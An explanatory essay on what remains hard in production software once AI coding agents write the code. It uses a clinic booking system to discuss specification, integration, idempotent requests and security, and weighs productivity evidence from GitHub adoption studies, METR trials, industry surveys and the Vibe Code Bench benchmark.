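# What remains hard in building production software when AI writes the code

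## What production software requires besides code

Production software is software that real users depend on. Until the mid-2020s, people wrote nearly all of its code by hand. AI systems now write much of it, and programmers, researchers and the companies that sell those systems disagree about how this has changed the difficulty of the work. Some say the hard part of software engineering is gone or disappearing. Others point to what a service needs besides code. Somebody has to decide who may see which data, protect the program from attacks, put it on servers, keep it running when many people use it at once, satisfy regulators, and make it usable.

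A coding assistant is any AI tool that helps write software. The first widely used ones completed the line a programmer was typing. A coding agent takes on a whole task and works through it in many steps, editing files across a project, running commands and tests, reading the error messages and revising its work. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* gives the release dates of several agents. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, released Claude Code in February 2025. GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released their own agents that May. GitHub's agent returns its work as a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it joins the main version. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the best models fixed about a third in mid-2024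 and roughly 95% two years later. Each of those problems comes with a clear description, which most clients don't provide.

In early 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by prompting an AI without reading the code it writes. In *Coding with AI*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 videos in which practitioners discussed using these tools, and put vibe coding at one end of a range and agentic coding at the other. In agentic coding, developers still break the problem into parts, decide on the architecture and check the results. Developers can use the same agent for either approach, and the difference is what they do with its output.

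### A booking system for a clinic

A medical clinic, for example, might want to put its appointments online. Patients pick a time and pay by card, receptionists move and cancel bookings, and doctors see the day's list with the reason for each visit. The system therefore stores health data and handles payments, and it has to connect to the clinic's existing patient-record system.

A demonstration of this is now very quick to build. Anyone with an idea at the music company Spotify can have a working prototype in an hour or two, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with one of Spotify's chief engineers. (Anthropic sells the tool, but the figure seems plausible.) The clinic's prototype would show a calendar, let a test patient book a slot and accept a test card number. Turning it into a service that patients can use would take at least nine more jobs.

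| Job | What it means for the clinic |
|---|---|
| Specifying the system | Deciding, for instance, whether a late cancellation costs the patient money, and who may waive the charge |
| Connecting to other systems | Reading and writing appointments in the patient-record system, in whatever format its maker chose |
| Access control | Establishing who each user is (authentication) and what that user may see or do (authorization) |
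| Finding other security flaws | Closing vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone make the software do what the clinic did not permit |
| Deployment | Putting the program on servers, with the right network settings and the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that let it reach the database and the payment company |
| Speed and availability | Staying up on a Monday morning when everybody books at once |
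| Compliance | Meeting health-privacy law and the card industry's rules, and being able to prove it to an auditor |
| Usability | Letting a patient with poor eyesight and an old phone finish a booking |
| Review and responsibility | Checking each change before it goes live, and answering for it if it was wrong |

Almost none of this shows in a demonstration. A booking page that leaks one patient's appointments to another looks the same to the person presenting it as a page that doesn't. When Karpathy built MenuGen, a small app, the code gave him less trouble than the services around it. In *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering* (2026), Christopher Meiklejohn compares the missing work to what a bridge requires besides the structure itself: load calculations, a plan for inspecting it over its lifetime, and building codes based on the lessons of earlier failures.

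The boundary between code and the rest is less clear than it looks in the table. A login check and most of the link to the record system are code, and an agent can write a login check in seconds. But unless somebody supplies them, the agent lacks the knowledge of which receptionist should see which notes, an account with the payment company, and a signature that an auditor will accept.

### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

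*No Silver Bullet* (1986), by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, is the classic statement of the claim that most of the difficulty in software lies outside writing it. Brooks wrote that the hard thing is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He used Aristotle's terms to distinguish essential difficulties from accidental ones, where "accidental" means incidental. Essential difficulties are inherent in software, and consist of working out the data, the relationships among them, the procedures, and how all of these interlock. Accidental difficulties accompany the production of software at a given time but are not inherent in it. They include expressing the design in a programming language and fitting it within the limits of a machine.

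He traced the essential difficulty to four properties of software, and the clinic's booking system has all of them. Software is complex, with a very large number of possible states. For example, a patient may be on the payment page when a receptionist moves the appointment. Software must also conform to systems that other people designed for their own reasons, and clever code in the booking system cannot make the patient-record system's format more sensible. It is under constant pressure to change, because users, laws and machines change. Finally, it is invisible, with several overlapping structures and no natural picture like the floor plan on which a client can spot a missing door.

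Brooks therefore predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring "even one order-of-magnitude improvement within a decade" in productivity, reliability or simplicity. The large gains of the past had come from removing accidental difficulty. The most important came from high-level programming languages, which most observers credited with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Unless the remaining accidental work took up more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it could not make the whole process ten times faster. Brooks believed that it took up much less.

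Brooks's prediction covered one decade and any single invention by itself, though people often quote it without those limits. He expected a sustained effort across many innovations to yield the tenfold gain eventually. Nothing that happened in 2026 can therefore refute the forecast. The arithmetic behind it does not depend on the date, and it applies to coding agents as well as to the programming languages of the 1980s.

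Brooks thought "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, worked only in well-defined fields such as sorting. He found it hard even to imagine how it could generalise to ordinary software, but coding agents have now done this. They also help a little with the essential part of the work. Brooks held that clients cannot fully specify a system until they have tried some versions of it, and he recommended rapid prototyping for that reason. A clinic that can use agents to try three booking procedures in a day will learn sooner which one it wants.

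His division between essential and accidental difficulty also differs from the division between coding and everything else. Matching the record system's format is an essential difficulty in his sense. Configuring a server's network settings involves hardly any coding, yet its difficulty is accidental, and a better tool could eliminate it. Anyone who claims that "the rest" of software engineering will stay hard therefore needs to specify which part.

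### Removed, shifted, or always elsewhere

Boris Cherny, the creator and head of Claude Code at Anthropic, made the best-known claim that coding is "solved", though his claim was narrower than the slogan it became. In *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, a Platformer interview from the spring of 2026, he gave what he called the full quote: coding is "solved for the kinds of coding that I do". He said his own codebases are small and fairly new, and that for large customers with big, complicated ones, such as NASA, "it's not solved yet". He also agreed with critics that coding is only part of the job, and estimated that typing code used to take up perhaps half of his working day. A few months earlier, Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* that Cherny had not edited a line by hand since November but still checked the code, because "you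 have to make sure it's safe".

The stronger view, that AI removes the hard parts altogether, depends on a forecast that AI will learn to do the other jobs too. Cherny sketched this forecast at a conference in June, as reported in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He said that Anthropic's first bottleneck had been writing code, then reviewing it, then maintainability and security, and that the company had put Claude to work on each in turn. His reviewing agents catch "pretty much every bug", he said, though a human still approves the change. The developer Laurie Voss goes further in *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026). Voss rates agents as very good at writing code and mediocre at everything that comes after it, from testing to scaling up, but assumes that the weakness is temporary because "there's nothing structural about those things" to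 keep agents from learning them. Voss acknowledges that this is an assumption and invites readers who reject it to stop reading. Even in Voss's account, the job of finding out what people want remains, which is the one Brooks named.

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who uses agents daily, holds the second position. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) writes that the hard part moved "from writing code to deciding whether to trust it". Code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph, and human reading speed has not changed. Gradient Institute reports that Fiona Fung, who leads the teams behind Claude Code, similarly told an interviewer that coding "is no longer the bottleneck" and that the open question is how to stay confident that what ships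 is correct.

River Lynn Bailey, in Test Double's *AI tooling may have solved coding, but not solutions delivery*, explains this with the theory of constraints, which Eliyahu Goldratt set out in *The Goal*, a 1984 novel about a failing factory. According to the theory, one stage or a few set the pace of the whole system at any time, and speeding up any other stage only piles up half-finished work in front of the slow one. If writing code was the constraint, Bailey argues, faster coding moves the constraint somewhere else. Others drop that condition, but a company where coding never held anything up would gain nothing from faster coding. Test Double sells help with software delivery, so its advice to measure the whole process first suits its business, though the advice also follows from the theory.

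That condition leads to the third position, that the hard parts were never in the code. On *Lenny's Podcast*, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, said engineers are responsible for knowing what is possible to build and what is worth building, weighing the trade-offs, and making the result fast and secure (Willison, 2026). Only the ability to "sit down and type out the code" is fading, he said. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, and they argue that better models alone will not overcome the resistance of the other two. This directly contradicts Voss, at least on delivery, and the future of the clinic's nine jobs depends on who is right.

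The slogan version of the third position, "code was never the hard part", has annoyed people who spent their careers on the code. Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, asks why, if coding is easy, programmers commanded large salaries, sat through gruelling interviews and read thousand-page textbooks, and why product managers, who decide what to build, did not earn more than they did. The pay is good evidence that coding was a scarce skill, but a scarce skill can still fill a minority of the hours in a project. Rašić also asks why software is so buggy if coding is easy. This argument is weaker, because Brooks argued that syntax errors are "fuzz" compared with the conceptual errors in most systems.

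In *Coding is NOT solved*, Alex Ewerlöf (2026) rejects the premise, shared by the three positions, that AI has dealt with the coding. He calls code "a side artifact of reaching clarity", so a team that doesn't write the code may also miss the understanding that comes from writing it. He accepts that nobody needs to read the code of a proof of concept or of software for personal use. That exempts the clinic's prototype, which is a proof of concept, but not its booking service.

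### A larger share or a larger amount

In these arguments, "shifted" can mean that the other jobs now make up a larger share of the work, or that those jobs now take more work than before. The two meanings are often confused. A made-up project shows the difference.

Suppose the clinic's system takes 100 hours to build, 30 for coding and 70 for everything else. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 3 hours and the project takes 73. The other work still takes 70 hours, but its share of the total has risen from 70% to 96%. The people doing it may well feel that the difficulty has moved, because they now spend almost all their time on specifications, access rules and audits.

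The project as a whole has become 1.37 times as fast, a long way short of ten. Even if the code cost nothing, the 70 hours would remain and the gain would stop at 100/70, or 1.43. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who applied the reasoning to machines with many processors. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

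1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast, and however large *s* grows, the result can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). Brooks's nine-tenths is the same formula: a ceiling of ten requires *p* = 0.9. With Cherny's estimate that typing code took half the day, the ceiling is two.

The law assumes that the other work stays the same, but it may change. The two remaining cases in the table below correspond to the rival forecasts.

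| Case | Coding (hours) | Other work (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 3 | 70 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Coding free | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Coding ten times faster, other work grows by 15 hours | 3 | 85 | 88 | 1.14 |
| Coding ten times faster, other work halves | 3 | 35 | 38 | 2.63 |

In the fourth case, the amount of other work has really grown, perhaps because reviewers now face unfamiliar code that no colleague wrote, or because the agent produced more code than the job needed. If the other work grew by 27 hours, the gain would disappear, and with any more growth the agent would slow the project down. Bailey describes teams whose pull requests land faster than ever while their release dates have stayed the same or slipped. Counting finished releases, rather than lines of code, could show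 how common this is. In the fifth case, which Cherny and Voss expect in the future, agents take on the other jobs as well. This is the only case in which the gain exceeds the ceiling.

Non-coding work per person can also grow, even when each project needs as much of it as before. A team that finishes a project in 73 hours instead of 100 will probably start something else. Over 100 hours it now completes 1.37 projects and spends 96 hours on specifications, security and the rest, up from 70.

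These figures count only projects that do the other 70 hours, but nothing in the software requires anyone to do them. A receptionist with an agent could have the clinic's system online and taking real bookings from patients after the first three hours, and it might look finished on the first day.

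## How much more software gets released

The clinic's 100-hour project is made up, so it can only illustrate the arithmetic. The largest study of real projects, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they started using an AI coding tool. The developers wrote far more code than before and released somewhat more software.

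### From lines of code to releases

The economists compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a pull request. For each generation, the economists measured six quantities, ranging from the code written to the software released. These include commits, which are saved bundles of changes with short descriptions, and GitHub releases, which are numbered versions that a project's owner publishes, usually with a list of what changed.

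The table gives the rise in each quantity 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted the tool, relative to their own earlier level.

| Quantity | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
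| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well. Projects rose by about 50% and releases by about 30%. These totals add up separate estimates from different groups of people, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 while others adopted agents in 2025. The economists could not isolate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, so the 30% covers only autocomplete and interactive agents.

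The 20% figure for interactive agents also averages tools with very different results. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code. For OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent, the estimates were about 1% or less and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The tools themselves may differ, or Claude Code may attract more sophisticated programmers, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

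The percentages describe the average developer, and they are larger than the change in total output because the least active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of the sample and by 62% in the most active quarter. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110, the first gains 100% and the second 10%. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

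The economists also counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month. The number of new apps on Google Play began to recover modestly after a long decline, while the number on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, changed little.

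People did not use more software as a result. Each month's new apps together collected about as many ratings on Apple's store, and as many downloads on Google's, in their first three months as earlier groups had. On the Chrome store, the total kept falling. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The economists say they cannot tell from their data whether the extra apps are worse or people have no more attention to give them.

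### What the matching can rule out

Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the economists constructed a comparison group. For each adopter, they looked for developers who had opened a pull request on the same calendar date one year earlier and had never visibly adopted any of the tools. Where they knew the adopter's start only from subscription records, they matched on the week instead of the date. From these developers, they chose the one whose number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over those eleven weeks, and subtracted the comparison developer's result from the adopter's.

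People often try a new tool when they are busy, and requiring a pull request on the matching date selects comparison developers who were busy too. Many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately, and drawing the comparison developers from the previous year avoids this problem. In the weeks before adoption, the two groups' output moved in parallel on all six measures.

However, the matching cannot account for developers' plans. A developer who installs Claude Code because a big project starts on Monday will write more code in the following months with or without it, and the earlier commits don't show that. To gauge the problem, the economists ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, a program that packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. Activity jumped after developers adopted either product, but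 the increase faded to nothing for GitHub Pro and settled at 23% for Docker, part of which may be a real benefit. The 109% rise in commits with interactive agents is far larger. The 20% rise in releases leaves a smaller margin for this bias, although the economists report that the two products had much smaller effects than AI at every stage.

The figures for autonomous agents have no comparison group, because nobody had commits from such agents before adoption. The release figures cover only 2,800 of about 17,300 Claude Code adopters, because a percentage change from zero is undefined and developers without a release in the eleven weeks before adoption had to be left out. The data come from public projects, which excludes most business software, including anything like the clinic's booking system. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot assistant, supplied confidential usage records.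 The economists name the Mack Institute at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator as funders.

The estimates also describe fairly early agents. The outcome data end in early 2026, so only people who adopted by about September 2025 could be followed for 21 weeks. Among the first Claude Code adopters, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The economists attribute the rise mainly to better models rather than to users' practice. If they are right, the later models of 2026 have probably increased the effect further.

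### How an elasticity of 0.25 limits the gain

To explain why the gain shrinks from stage to stage, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as combining two inputs, the previous stage's output and the effort people put in at that stage. A pull request, for example, takes commits plus the work of assembling and judging them. The value of extra commits depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs combine only in fixed proportions, as car bodies and wheels do, so extra wheels add nothing. At one or above, enough of one input can raise output without limit while the other stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25.

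If the AI-assisted input becomes *A* times as large and human effort stays the same, their formula for the growth in output is

(*w* × *A*^ρ + 1 − *w*)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity and *w* is the weight of the AI-assisted input, meaning the share of a small increase in that input that carries over to output. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, and the formula simplifies to 1 divided by the cube root of (*w*/*A*³ + 1 − *w*).

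This example assumes, purely for illustration, that the two inputs have equal weights, so *w* = 0.5. *A* is 2.8, the factor by which commits grew with all three generations of tools. *A*³ is about 22, and the sum under the cube root is 0.5/22 + 0.5, or 0.523. Nearly tripling one input therefore multiplies output by 1.24, a 24% increase. With unlimited AI input, the first term disappears and the factor becomes 1.26, only two percentage points more.

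This ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited amount of one input would double output, which is also the ceiling in Amdahl's law when coding takes half the time. With an elasticity of 0.75, an unlimited amount would multiply output by eight.

The economists fitted a weight of about 0.75 to their data, higher than in the illustration. At that weight, a 2.8-fold increase adds 52% at a single stage, and unlimited input adds 59%. But new lines of code must pass through five more stages before release, and each stage reduces the gain. Applying the formula five times to the 228% increase in lines that came with autocomplete gives the middle column below.

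| Quantity | Rise according to the formula | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

The agreement is limited evidence for the formula, because the economists chose the weight and the elasticity to fit these same five numbers. Under the formula with these fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%.

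Interactive agents raised releases by 20%. In the model, this could happen only if the agents also helped with the later stages, and the economists reach the same conclusion from the agents' unexpectedly large effects on files, commits and pull requests. Some of the other work has therefore already moved to agents, as Cherny and Voss predicted, but only a small part so far.

The 0.25 is a rough figure. It comes from autocomplete alone, and the economists call their model highly stylised and the exercise suggestive. The model also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but a developer who saves ten hours of typing can spend some of them on review. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer recommends companies make this change deliberately, with smaller teams and more people merging, releasing and maintaining software.

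### Timing the same work with and without AI

Counts of commits and releases don't show how long the work took. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured that directly. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Random assignment rules out bias from people's reasons for adopting a tool, which matching cannot do.

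In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so a small slowdown is possible for both groups.

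METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from its data. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people further. Some participants ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and could not easily say how long any one task had taken. METR regards its new data as only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

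A developer who finishes each task 4% sooner can still double the number of commits by running agents in parallel or taking on jobs that were previously not worth doing. METR looked into the second possibility by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected such a gap because, for example, a researcher can now have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a long time but may hardly matter to the project.

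METR warns that the answers to its survey are "not necessarily grounded in reality". Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was recording a slowdown among a different group of developers. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

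### Figures from CircleCI and Atlassian

Two software companies publish regular figures on the same question, and each sells products for the stages after coding. CircleCI sells continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests every proposed change. Atlassian sells planning and collaboration software, and promotes Rovo Dev, its AI tool for coding and review, in *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. Atlassian bases its AI strategy on the premise that most friction lies outside coding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Devs are spending only 16% of their time coding* (2026). A finding that coding has sped up while everything after it remains slow helps both companies sell their products, but it also agrees with the economists' results.

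Programmers usually develop a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the project, and merge it into the main branch when it is ready. Releases normally come from the main branch. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on more than 22 million runs of automated workflows from August 2026. The number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen by 40% since the first quarter, and the number on main branches by 17%. The median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, as it had in the second quarter. The busiest 5% ran 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier.

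Earlier reports showed a similar gap. In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that the median team's activity had grown by 15% on feature branches and fallen by 7% on the main branch. In July, it reported growth for the year of 7.7% on feature branches and zero on main. The three reports use different measures and starting points, so their figures cannot be read as a trend.

Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that an automated test run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature, and considers throughput on feature branches effectively meaningless. The gap between the branches is not necessarily waste, because the kind of prototyping Brooks recommended leaves abandoned feature branches behind.

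In the survey for Atlassian's *developer experience report 2025* (2025), 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. In Atlassian's survey a year later, the share was 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), and only 28% noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. The Swiss news site Inside IT gives the share as 25% in *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). It also reports that 87% of the practitioners still found that AI helped them write and ship code faster, while 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-written code.

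The fall from 68% to 26% is too steep to take at face value. Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in 2025, but about 1,100 practitioners and 400 leaders in 2026, and the difference between the groups may explain part of the fall. People may also stop noticing the time AI saves once they are used to working with it. METR's warning about self-reports applies to both years. Its developers felt faster in early 2025 but were slower, so the 68% may well have been too high.

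### Whether releases measure value

Counting releases comes close to measuring what users receive. An agent's wordy code inflates line counts, but a release still requires somebody to decide that a version is ready for other people.

But a release can contain one corrected typo or a year's work. If AI makes each release bigger, the number of releases won't reflect the gain. For each week, the economists count only how many of a developer's recent projects published at least one release, so their measure doesn't change when a project goes from one release a week to five. Many online services never publish a GitHub release. The clinic's developer, for example, would update the program on the server, possibly several times a day. Release counts also don't measure quality, and DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has linked AI use to less stable releases.

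The true gain in value could therefore be higher or lower than 30%, but two pieces of evidence suggest it is much smaller than the gain in code. In the app stores, supply grew but use did not. In METR's survey, even people with good reason to be enthusiastic reported a smaller gain in value than in speed. Neither source covers private business systems, where most of the money in software probably is. A tool that a receptionist builds for one clinic, for example, may create value without appearing in any of these figures.

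### Whether the gap is only a delay

Releases come after code, so some delay is inevitable. In the economists' data, lines and commits increase immediately after adoption, while the effect on releases builds up gradually. Organisations also take time to rearrange their work around a new tool. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics", and American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s.

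Little's law, a formula from 1961 that Confident Commit applies to software teams, helps to distinguish a temporary delay from a lasting limit. In a stable system, the average time a piece of work takes equals the amount of work in progress divided by the rate at which the team finishes it. If a team has 20 changes in progress and completes ten a week, each change takes two weeks on average. If agents let it keep 40 in progress and it still completes ten a week, each takes four. Waiting does not help, because the team will catch up only if it also reviews, tests and merges faster.

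Some teams seem to be releasing more software. Main-branch activity on CircleCI, which was flat or falling in the company's earlier reports, was up 17% in August. The share of main-branch runs that succeeded had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were repairing broken main branches sooner. But this was a year and a half after the release of Claude Code, and feature-branch activity was still growing more than twice as fast. Delay probably accounts for part of the gap, and the rest will close only as fast as people or agents take over the work between finishing a change and releasing it.

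## Specifying the system and connecting it to existing ones

Before anyone writes code for the clinic's booking system, somebody has to decide what it should do in every situation patients and staff will create. Some of those decisions depend on the patient-record system it has to connect to.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A clinic manager who asks for a booking system will probably mention that patients can cancel. But parents may also cancel for their children, carers for people with dementia, and receptionists for patients who phone. A doctor who falls ill cancels a whole day of appointments. Each of these five can cancel well ahead, in the last 24 hours or after the appointment time, and the patient may or may not have paid, which makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 cases. Most don't need a rule of their own, but an agent told only that late cancellations incur a fee may charge all the sick doctor's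 patients.

The receptionists could answer nearly all of these questions, but they have never had to write the answers down. Complaints about the finished program can be just as incomplete. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, draws on hundreds of failures in more than 15 applications. Users describe what they see on the screen, while agents work from the code. "The cancel button doesn't work" may mean that the slot stayed blocked or that the refund never arrived, and an agent may fix the wrong problem.

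When two patients want the same slot, timing matters as well as policy. The obvious program checks whether the doctor is free at 10:20 and, if so, saves the booking. If Anna's and Ben's requests arrive a few milliseconds apart, the program may check the slot for both before saving either booking. It then finds the slot free both times and sends both patients a confirmation. One person testing the program will almost never see this happen. The usual fix is a database rule that refuses a second appointment with the same doctor and start time, whatever the program does.

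That rule must ignore cancelled appointments, or nobody could book a slot that another patient gave up. If visits vary in length, it must compare whole periods, because a 40-minute visit at 10:00 overlaps with one at 10:20. Many clinics also deliberately fit urgent patients into a full morning, which a strict rule would prevent. An agent may well add the rule without being told, but it has no way of knowing about the urgent patients. The clinic must also decide how long to hold a slot while a patient types in a card number.

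### Fitting the record system

Health record software commonly exchanges data in formats from the standards organisation HL7. The older format, version 2, uses lines of text with vertical bars between the fields, while the newer one, FHIR, uses the kind of structured data that websites exchange. Two systems can follow the same standard and still differ on details, such as whether a missed visit counts as cancelled. Version 2 messages can also leave out the time zone. A program that compensates by adding a fixed number of hours will work until the clocks change, and then every appointment will be an hour off.

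The two systems also identify patients differently, the booking system by email address and the record system by record number. Matching on name and date of birth works for most people, but not for someone who has changed surname or whose name a receptionist misspelled. If the program misses a match, it may create a second, empty record, and the doctor will see no allergies listed. If it makes a wrong match, it puts one patient's reason for visiting into another's file. A stricter matching rule makes fewer wrong matches but misses more correct ones, so the clinic has to choose how strict to be and who resolves doubtful cases.

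### One booking, sent twice

Suppose a patient on a train books the 10:20 slot and pays a $40 deposit. The clinic's server saves the booking, but the train enters a tunnel and the reply never reaches the phone. After ten seconds the request times out.

The phone cannot detect whether the request or the reply was lost. If the request was lost, the patient has no appointment, so the phone should send the request again. If the reply was lost, the appointment already exists, and resending the request would book it twice. The solution is a unique request key, a long random number that the phone creates when the patient presses the button and attaches to every copy of that request.

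| Event | Without a request key | With a request key |
|---|---|---|
| The first request arrives | The server books 10:20 and charges $40 | The server books 10:20, charges $40 and stores the key with its reply |
| The reply gets lost and the phone sends the request again | The server finds 10:20 taken and reports this | The server finds the key and sends the first reply again |
| The patient reads the screen | The patient picks 10:40 and pays another $40 | The patient sees a confirmation for 10:20 |
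| Result | Two appointments, $80 | One appointment, $40 |

In the middle column, the rule against double booking correctly blocked a second attempt to take the slot, but that attempt came from the first patient trying again.

The key helps only if the code handles it properly. The phone must reuse the same key when it resends a request, and a program that creates a new key for each attempt will pass any test in which no reply gets lost. The server must save the key and the booking in one transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. Otherwise a crash between the two writes could leave a booking without its key. The database must also refuse a second copy of any key, in case both requests arrive at once. A developer can check all this by discarding the server's first reply and then counting appointments and charges, and an agent can write that test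 if someone thinks to ask for it.

The charge happens at the payment company, outside the clinic's database, so no single transaction covers both the charge and the database update. This is why payment companies such as Stripe accept a request key with each charge.

The record system is a third place where something can fail, since it may be down for maintenance when a patient books. The server can save the message for the record system in the same transaction as the booking, and a background program can then keep sending it until the record system acknowledges receipt. The program may send a message twice, so the record system has to recognise duplicates. If the record system has no field for a request key, the program can search it for the booking's number before sending the message again.

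The record system also sends messages back when a receptionist moves an appointment there, and these can arrive twice or in the wrong order. If "moved to 11:00" arrives before the earlier "moved to 10:40", a program that applies whichever message arrived last will show the wrong time. The program has to check a version number or timestamp and ignore the older message. Comparing the two appointment lists every night would catch most of the remaining errors.

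The clinic should decide whether to accept bookings while the record system is down. If it does, a receptionist may give someone on the phone a slot that is already booked.

### Vibe Code Bench

Benchmarks can't easily measure whether an agent guesses a clinic's unwritten rules, because a fair test needs a right answer. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead give the agent the requirements and measure whether it can build a whole working application from them.

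*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 web applications, such as one for reserving parking spaces, in non-technical language. The model has up to five hours to build each one. Another AI then uses the application in a browser as a user would, running 6 to 23 tests of about ten steps each. In the original version, a test passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded. An application's score is the share of its tests that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 applications.

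In March the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62%. It scored 71% on the 37 applications that needed no outside service and 30% on the seven that needed both email and card payments. Seven is a small sample, and those applications may have been harder in other ways, but the other models' average also fell by more than half. When an application started but failed a test, the most common reason (47%) was that the model had left out a feature the description asked for. Models that opened their application in a browser more often while building it tended to score higher.

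By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 83.5%, according to *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) from Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark. Each application took the model about 41 minutes and cost $22. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.6% at 58 cents per application. In November, Vals AI had changed the grading so that a test counts only if every step succeeds, and a second AI now checks each failure against screenshots. All scores fell, so the rise from 62% to 83.5% understates the improvement.

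These scores are limited evidence about a system like the clinic's because the model works in a prepared environment. Vals AI wanted descriptions clear enough that independent developers could each build an application that passes every test. Product managers checked that everything in the tests followed from the description, so they had already settled questions such as who may cancel. The model also starts with a running database and login service, test versions of the email and payment services, and the keys and addresses for all of them.

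Each application starts with no old data and no record system with its own format. The browser agent uses separate accounts and data for each test, so Anna and Ben would rarely request the same slot at the same moment. The services run in the same environment as the application, so they probably lose far fewer replies than a phone on a train. Tran and colleagues also did not measure security or code quality. A score of 83.5% means that, on average, about five of six features in a short, clear description work completely when one user tries them.

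### SaaSBench

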